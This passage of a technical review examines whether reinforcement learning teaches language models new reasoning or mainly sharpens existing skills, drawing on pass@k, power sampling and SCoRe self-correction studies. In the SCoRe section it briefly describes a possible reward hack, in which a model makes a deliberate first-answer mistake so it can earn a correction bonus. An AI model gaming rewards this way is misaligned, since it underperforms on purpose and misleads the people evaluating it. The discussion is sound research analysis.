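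Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the probabilities for each token separately. Suppose a model can write three answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, and the other two begin with B and have a probability of 0.3 each.

- Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time.
- A temperature of 1/4 compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and begins with B 84% of the time.
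- Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and begins with A 61% of the time.

Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one very probable answer over a first step that leads to several less probable ones.

The method approximates because listing every possible answer is impossible. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on their probabilities. After ten attempts, the model adds another block. Karan and Du estimate that this uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

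On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, and GRPO raised it to 78.5%. Power sampling therefore achieved 87% of GRPO's improvement. But lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, which accounts for about three quarters of power sampling's improvement. On a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

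When Zhang and colleagues repeated power sampling, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.10% to 73.45%, only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the difference from the original result comes from the baseline, since they compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already fairly low. They also used different models and a different training run. Power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, while ordinary sampling solved 408, so the method mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

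On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 10.00% to 9.58% on the 2024 problems and rose from 9.58% to 13.75% on the 2025 problems, where always taking the most probable token gave 13.33%. Qwen3-8B-Base scored slightly lower on both sets. The share of answers that broke off without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition.

A better sampler might still work. Karan and Du limited answers to 3,072 tokens. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 but kept the same number of blocks and rewrites, so each block was much longer. Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more rewrites.

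Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model's confidence shows where training makes a difference. A classifier that used mainly this confidence scored 0.97 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at finding the 10% of positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most. But applying power sampling only at positions the classifier picked left pass@1 at 9.84%. The base model's uncertainty can therefore help locate these positions, but it isn't enough to determine which word to write there.

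### What the borrowed tokens do

The argument that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has is that it changes few of the model's decisions. The base model wrote 96% of the text in the combined answers, and those answers still achieved most of the gain from reinforcement learning. If the training had taught the model new mathematics, a small number of borrowed words should not have been enough to do this.

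Even at 4%, the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, because the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens. Each of those tokens also becomes part of the base model's input, so it can change everything that follows. On its own, the base model wrote answers about half as long as the combined ones.

These tokens were mostly ordinary content words rather than prompts to reflect. The team examined 38 successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text in these answers, 74.7% were ordinary content words and 11.8% were formatting. Opening words, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up only 2.6%.

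One of these problems is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. The combined answer added them to get 118. The base model's next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". A check for overlap followed, which showed that (0, 0) belongs to both families and corrected the total to 117. The base model wrote most of this check itself. It could do the necessary algebra, but none of its 16 attempts on its own included a check for overlap.

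Replacements could also prevent a mistake instead of starting a check. In a problem about a game where a player may remove one or four tokens, the base model was about to write that a player tries to remove 2, and the trained model replaced the 2 with a 4. This left the base model with no mistake to correct. Only 2.2% of the replacements were numbers, but one wrong number can ruin a solution.

Raising a doubt at the right point didn't always lead to a correct answer either. In one geometry problem, the combined answer relied on the assumption that the diagonals of a rhombus lie along the axes. The trained model then supplied a "Wait", which was followed by a correct objection to this assumption. The rest of the answer still relied on it and ended with 959 instead of the correct 480. The trained model also failed this problem in all its attempts.

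### More attempts per problem

The base model's own abilities also contributed to the combination's results. In a larger run, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model alone solved 61.4% and the base model alone solved 61.6%. By 256 attempts, the base model had caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had reported for other models. The combination's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain.

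Zhang and colleagues tested whether using two models was enough to explain this. They had the trained model write 92% of the answers in full and the base model write the rest. This mixture matched the combination's pass@1 but solved only 61.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, so the benefit came from combining the models within each answer. The combined answers were also more varied, with 9.7 different openings in 16 attempts compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

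So the trained model's choices are useful even when the base model writes most of the text, and most of the gain in accuracy is possible without losing as much variety as the trained model did. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning created new ways of solving problems, because the combination is a third system that neither model matches by itself. The combination also ran two models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal compute.

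### Whether knowing when to correct is a skill

On the "when, not how" view, reinforcement learning teaches a model only when to use skills it already has. That would still be much of error correction, because a model must detect and locate an error before it can fix it. In the problem with the overlapping families, the base model could fix the error, but the trained model provided the signal to reconsider. Huang and colleagues' chat models also improved only when an answer key was used to decide whether they should try again.

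A base model that repairs its work only when another model writes "Wait" at the right moment can fix errors, but it isn't yet correcting itself, because the other model supplies the hint. If training adds the ability to notice errors, it adds a skill, even if that skill changes few words. The base model's uncertainty at the right positions isn't enough to count as noticing, because a model can be uncertain about its next word for unrelated reasons, such as a choice between "the" and "we".

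Wang and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that at least one model, Olmo-3-7B, learned when to check its work during pre-training, probably from the synthetic reasoning in its data. Given a fixed opening and no further cues about when to check, it does so in nearly every answer and scores as well as its trained version. The team counted phrases and right answers but not corrected errors, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from catching mistakes.

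Whether reinforcement learning elicits self-correction or teaches part of it therefore seems to depend on what the base model was trained on. For Qwen3-4B-Base on hard problems, the opening produced about a third of the gain, and no method supplied the rest without the trained model's help. Zhang and colleagues suggest isolating the effect of when reflection occurs by borrowing only the trained model's reflective words, at the places where it would write them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. They haven't run this experiment. Reflective words were a small share of the replacements they examined, so much of the gain may come from ordinary words that keep a solution from going wrong.

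## Does the trained model solve problems the base model cannot?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should be able to solve every problem the trained model can, given enough samples. Unlike steering or borrowed tokens, this test doesn't alter the base model's output and only requires more samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on many pairs of base and trained models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With enough samples, the base models solved as many problems as the trained ones, and usually more.

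### Base models catch up

Most of the trained models came from other groups. They included Zeng and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

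With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models' scores rose faster, and they caught up with the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The team saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

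To track the change during training, the team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
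| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell slightly. On the 821 new Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256 for these problems. The loss therefore isn't inevitable, but none of the five clearly beat the base model.

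Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and it almost certainly solves both within 256 attempts, so its pass@256 is close to 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model alone solved four problems and the trained model alone solved one.

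They also measured how probable the base model found the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds the tokens in a text, and it would be 1 if the model were certain of every token. The trained model's solutions to two AIME problems had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical answers. But perplexity is an average, so a few improbable tokens barely change it in a long solution. Those few tokens could still matter, because changing about 4% of the tokens produced most of the gain in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment.

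### Learning from another model's solutions

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, while the version trained with reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not.

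The comparison favours distillation, because the distilled model learned from the solutions of a far larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either reinforcement learning (DAPO) or supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning model scored 55.2% and the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%. Fine-tuning still had an advantage, because it used worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning had to start from the model's own output.

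### Lucky answers

A program that guessed a random whole number from 0 to 999 on each attempt would answer a given AIME problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess this way, but a high pass@1024 on the AIME still needs to be checked for lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning in at least one solution. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and from the trained model for four of six. Luck is also an unlikely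 explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

But reading solutions by hand isn't fully reliable. The paper prints a solution by Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning with reflection. In the problem, a town has 900 people, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, and the question is how many own all four.

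The ownerships add up to 2,024. The model's first equation is equivalent to 900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X, which is correct and gives X = 73. But the model added wrongly and got a negative number. It wrote that a number of residents can't be negative, so there must be an error, and tried again. Its second attempt ended in 900 = 1,924, which it also rejected. In its third attempt, it used 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it still answered 73.

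This base model twice detected, unprompted, that something had gone wrong. It never found the faulty addition, but it reached the right answer by accident, so pass@k counts the attempt as a success.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that right answers reached through wrong reasoning explain much of the base models' apparent advantage. The paper's measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are right. If 2 of 16 attempts have the right answer, pass@8 is 0.77, but if only one of those two has sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@8 is 0.50.

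They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

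Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to grade the solutions, because there were too many for people to read. They ran it several times on each solution, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the grades, and confirmed some difficult cases by hand. The model still has to grade whether the reasoning is complete as well as accurate, and it may grade a base model's terse solutions more harshly than a trained model's detailed ones. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

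The two teams' findings are easier to reconcile than their papers' titles suggest, because the teams measured different things. Yue and colleagues found that the base model usually produced at least one sound solution, while Wen and colleagues found that the trained model produced sound solutions sooner.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for right answers should favour sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and a share p of the rollouts is sound. In a large group, GRPO's average advantage is then

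- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound rollouts,
- −p(α − β)/σ for flawed ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common on average, but it still rewards each flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly, yet many of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

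### What zero successes can show

One sound solution shows that the base model can reach the answer. If every attempt fails, the model may still have a success rate that is low but above zero. For n independent attempts that all fail, a common rule puts the upper limit on that rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts, 0.3% for 1,024 and 0.02% for 16,384.

Repeated failures can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so any finite text has some chance of appearing. Even a model that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, so it is more useful to ask whether the base model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem in a realistic number of attempts.

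The sampling settings can affect the answer too. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p, which limits each step to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set will never appear, however many samples they draw.

### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. The ProRL team, led by Mingjie Liu at NVIDIA, argued in 2025 that it would, and claimed in their paper's title that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, the team argued that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore properly. The team used GRPO with several changes to keep the model exploring, such as regularly updating the reference copy that the drift penalty compares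 the model with.

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not a base model. This small model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. ProRL's results can therefore show what long training adds to such a model, but not whether the original base model could already solve the same problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL models with their starting point on 3,404 problems in mathematics, programming, science, factual recall and puzzles. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the test. With the second version of ProRL, they found:

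- 2,388 problems that both models solved;
- 48 that only the trained model solved;
- 175 that only the starting model solved;
- 793 that neither solved.

Chance doesn't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. Some problems will change category by chance, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may or may not succeed in a given thousand, but about as many should move in each direction.

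The gains were concentrated in particular puzzles. An earlier ProRL model still outperformed its base model at the largest number of attempts on colouring graphs with 20 points and on two other puzzles. On a different set of hard graph-colouring problems, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the base and trained models solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

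On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Random guessing would do very well with that many attempts, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning. The losses on puzzles and other tests are stronger evidence. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also found more losses than gains in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, although these losses were small.

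### Combining steps

Another objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that training can make a model able to solve a problem in practice without teaching it any new steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If training raises the reliability of each step to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

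In this example, the base model has about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so sampling would probably still show that it can. With twenty steps, it would need about a million attempts on average to succeed once, while the trained model would succeed 12% of the time. Whether training seems to create an ability therefore depends on how long the task is and how many attempts the experimenter makes.

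Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented systems of calculation. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven, and the model has to combine moves forward and back along a line. For example, FWD(ad) is 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) is 33 steps back, so together they make BACK(ec), or 30 steps back. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

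Before training, the models failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, and their average success rate on this solved group was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps correlated with its accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

The models had therefore learned to solve longer problems reliably without practising any. The paper overstates the result when it describes problems with no success in 128 attempts as effectively impossible for the starting model, because the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. In the paper's own example, five steps that each succeed 30% of the time give a 0.24% chance of solving the problem, and a model with that chance would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about a quarter of the time. Most of the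 starting models were also post-trained, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what pre-training provides. Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had already mastered.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the model can combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), argue that reinforcement learning can teach this too, once a model has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with theirs, using chains of calculations in which each part uses the previous result. When fine-tuning had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved performance. Without those examples it did not help, although the model could do each part on its own.

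*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two skills together. The models had to work out how to combine the skills, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues' problems spelled out the operations.

Training on combined problems seems to work better than training on single ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of three-problem chains after training on linked pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training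 on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the structure of solutions in the number game Countdown by representing each one as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used new tree shapes. They learned balanced trees, which split the work evenly, before lopsided ones. Pass@k would miss these structural changes because it measures only whether a model solved a puzzle.

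### Where training can add something

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. Each model had 100 million parameters and was pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied GRPO using problems from one of four ranges of operation counts, and drew 128 attempts per test problem. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

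On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by as much as 42 points. The base model occasionally solved problems of this length, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not have this effect.

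The team concludes that reinforcement learning adds ability when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. The team thinks Yue and colleagues found no gain because pre-training had already covered mathematics and code well.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B failed 31% of the new Omni-MATH problems in all 256 attempts. It had room to improve, yet its score fell. Perhaps too few of the training problems were at the edge of its ability, or training for longer on the same 2,000 problems narrowed its range of solutions. A model of 100 million parameters trained on only one kind of problem may also behave differently from one trained on the web.

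A second experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggests that a new setting may need to appear in only a small share of the pre-training text for reinforcement learning to extend the model's skills to it. They wrote some problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how much of the pre-training text consisted of the simplest problems in that setting. When the share was 0.1% or less, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

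In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both sides of this question in small Qwen models. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of these problems with one sample (pass@1), 78% with eight, and all 29 with 64. Training made the model solve them more reliably, but the base model could already find the solutions.

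For another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, much of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the format the reward required. After 600 steps, the share of answers that were correct and in that format had risen from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format had risen only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Scoring a base model with a strict checker can therefore understate what it can do.

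When the team continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of problems answered correctly in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest gain in reasoning itself. The test was small, though. The confidence intervals they report for the same model correspond to 120 problems, so the gain would be 13 problems. They also sampled the starting model only on the earlier 29 problems, not on those that the longer training fixed, so it may have been able to solve these as well.

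### Restarting and repairing

Almost all of these studies count solved problems but not errors or corrections. Yue and colleagues' main finding is that trained models are more reliable on problems the base model sometimes solves. Without those counts, the improvement could come from more self-correction or from fewer initial mistakes.

Large k is also a poor substitute for self-correction, because each new attempt starts from the beginning. In the earlier ten-step problem, where each step is right half the time, a model that starts over after every failure needs about 1,000 complete attempts on average. A model that detects each wrong step immediately and redoes it needs only about 20 single-step tries, two per step. Both models are equally good at individual steps, but the second can finish in one answer because it can also detect its errors.

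Self-correction can help even when error detection is imperfect. If the model detects 80% of its wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and redoes each step until it finds no error, each step ends up correct 83% of the time, and all ten are correct about 16% of the time. Self-correction could therefore produce the kind of improvement in steps that Wang, Li and colleagues describe. Better first tries could also produce it, and they accounted for most of the gain in Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

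To separate the two, a researcher would have to record whether each step was right the first time or only after a repair. The synthetic problems used by Zhang, Neubig and Yue would suit this because a program already checks every step of each solution.

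## Rewarding self-correction, from a second answer to long tasks

Ordinary RLVR rewards a right answer however the model reached it, so self-correction becomes more common only if it raises the score. Training can also reward the correction itself. This is easiest when a model answers a question twice, because a checker can score both answers and compare them. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a method for this in 2024, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning).

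### Fine-tuning on successful corrections

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before this training, the model's score on competition mathematics fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers without being told whether they were right.

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on cases in which it corrected itself. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions. STaR used the model's own successful revisions. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presented them as a revision. They also ran each version with extra pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table gives percentages of 500 MATH problems, with SCoRe for comparison.

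| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with extra pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with extra pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

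STaR's examples only showed wrong answers becoming right ones, so the model never saw a case where it should keep its answer. After training, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. With Pair-SFT on the extra pairs, revising never changed whether the model's answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The fine-tuned models often copied their first answer unchanged.

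They found another problem by testing the Pair-SFT model on two sets of first answers, a fixed set from the original model and a set from the model at that point in training. During training, the model got better at correcting the fixed answers and worse at correcting its own. Fine-tuning changes which mistakes a model makes, but the training examples still show how to correct the old ones.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning can collapse too

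Reinforcement learning avoids outdated examples because the model always trains on its current answers. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest form, which rewarded a correct second answer. Both answers became more accurate, but the accuracy gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer.

The model earns the same reward for a correct second answer whether it corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a right one. On problems it has practised many times, repeating works just as well. On new problems, where the first answer is more often wrong, a model that has learned to repeat has little skill at correction.

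SCoRe makes repetition less profitable in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Its first answers therefore keep their mistakes, and it can earn more only by correcting them.
2. Both answers then earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement.

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

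Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total rewards for the two answers would be:

- 3 for wrong, then right;
- 2 for right both times;
- 0 for wrong both times;
- −1 for right, then wrong.

These totals also show that rewarding corrections could lead to reward hacking, because a model could get more reward by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it than by answering correctly both times. SCoRe's model showed no sign of learning to do this, since its first answers were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus. The penalty for drifting from the original model may have helped prevent it.

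### What the 15.6-point gain consists of

The paper's headline figure, a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, is the difference between gaining 4.4 points on the second answer and losing 11.2. It doesn't mean that the model corrected an extra 15.6% of the problems.

Most of the difference came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 percentage points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. The second figure slightly understates the improvement in correcting wrong answers, because the trained model had fewer of them to correct. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10% before training.

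The headline gain also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. With Self-Refine, another way of prompting for revisions, that model lost only 1.0 point on its second answer, and SCoRe's advantage over it is 5.4 points.

Rewarding only single answers gave the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%, but accuracy dropped to 59.4% on the second answers. So reinforcement learning on single answers made revision less harmful but didn't make it useful. Without the first stage of SCoRe, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. These drops are only 11 and 9 problems out of 500, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes.

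After SCoRe, correcting attempts also raised accuracy more than making extra ones, which answers a concern Huang and colleagues had raised about earlier work. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then taking the most common raised it by 10.5 points.

### Correcting computer code

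Few studies of software count how often a model recovers from its own errors, but Kumar and colleagues did so on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a different set of tasks. The model attempted each task, then revised its answer without seeing any test results. Before training, revision fixed 7.9% of the programs and broke 4.9%. After training, revision fixed 15.2% and broke 3.0%. First attempts were about as accurate as before (52.4%, down from 53.7%), so better revision accounts for the whole rise in final accuracy, from 56.7% to 64.6%.

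They also had the models repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. SCoRe raised the success rate from 47.3% to 60.6%, and Pair-SFT did nearly as well, at 59.8%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own HumanEval programs, its success rate fell by 1.8 points. So a test that uses another model's bugs can greatly overstate how well a model corrects its own.

The tasks were short, and the models revised each program only once. An agent that works on a large program for hours has many more chances to make mistakes, and nobody prompts it to check its work at the right moment.

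### Training on planted mistakes

If fine-tuning on a model's old mistakes fails because the mistakes change, training on a wider range of possible mistakes might help. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. The models were post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

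In one training example, the solution requires adding 9,872 and 86,380. The researchers inserted a wrong sum, 106,252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum, 96,252. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong sum. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four such errors.

The planted errors closely resembled real ones. The team collected 100 multiplication errors from each model after it had trained only on correct solutions, and generated 10,000 planted errors for each. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors matched a planted one digit for digit.

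The trained models still failed to recognise many real errors. The team cut off solutions just after a mistake and let the models continue. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the real ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the real ones. Qwen recognised 78% of the real errors on multiplication but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

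The team's explanation is that real errors depend on their context, which is still there when the model tries the step again.

This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a model has to practise on its own current mistakes. But the experiment included no models trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks, so it can't show that reinforcement learning would have worked better. The real errors also came from a sister model, not the model being tested. And the training did help a little on Sudoku, where Qwen and Llama solved about 10 percentage points more of the puzzles, perhaps because checking a move is easier than finding one.

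Cai and colleagues had more success with planted wrong turns in Countdown, but those wrong turns were part of a search. A player can recognize a failed combination of numbers by comparing its result with the target, but has no such check for a miscalculated sum.

### When every attempt fails

SCoRe started from a model that already solved about half the problems. On harder tasks, a model may rarely or never earn a reward, whether or not it corrects itself along the way. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of K rollouts is

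1 − (1 − p)^K

With 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 81% if the success rate is 10%, 15% if it is 1%, and 1.6% if it is 0.1%. A group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal. If all 32 problems in one of R1-Zero's training batches had a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of the training steps would contain no successes.

Partial progress doesn't count either. A rollout that fixes four mistakes and fails on a fifth gets the same score as one that fixes none.

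Such problems are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a standard training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the model solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) identified 1,346 problems that its best ordinary reinforcement learning run never solved in 4 million generations. A guided form of self-play, in which a model helps to create its own training material, eventually solved close to 10% of them. Continuing the same training can therefore be a very inefficient way to solve problems that another method can solve.

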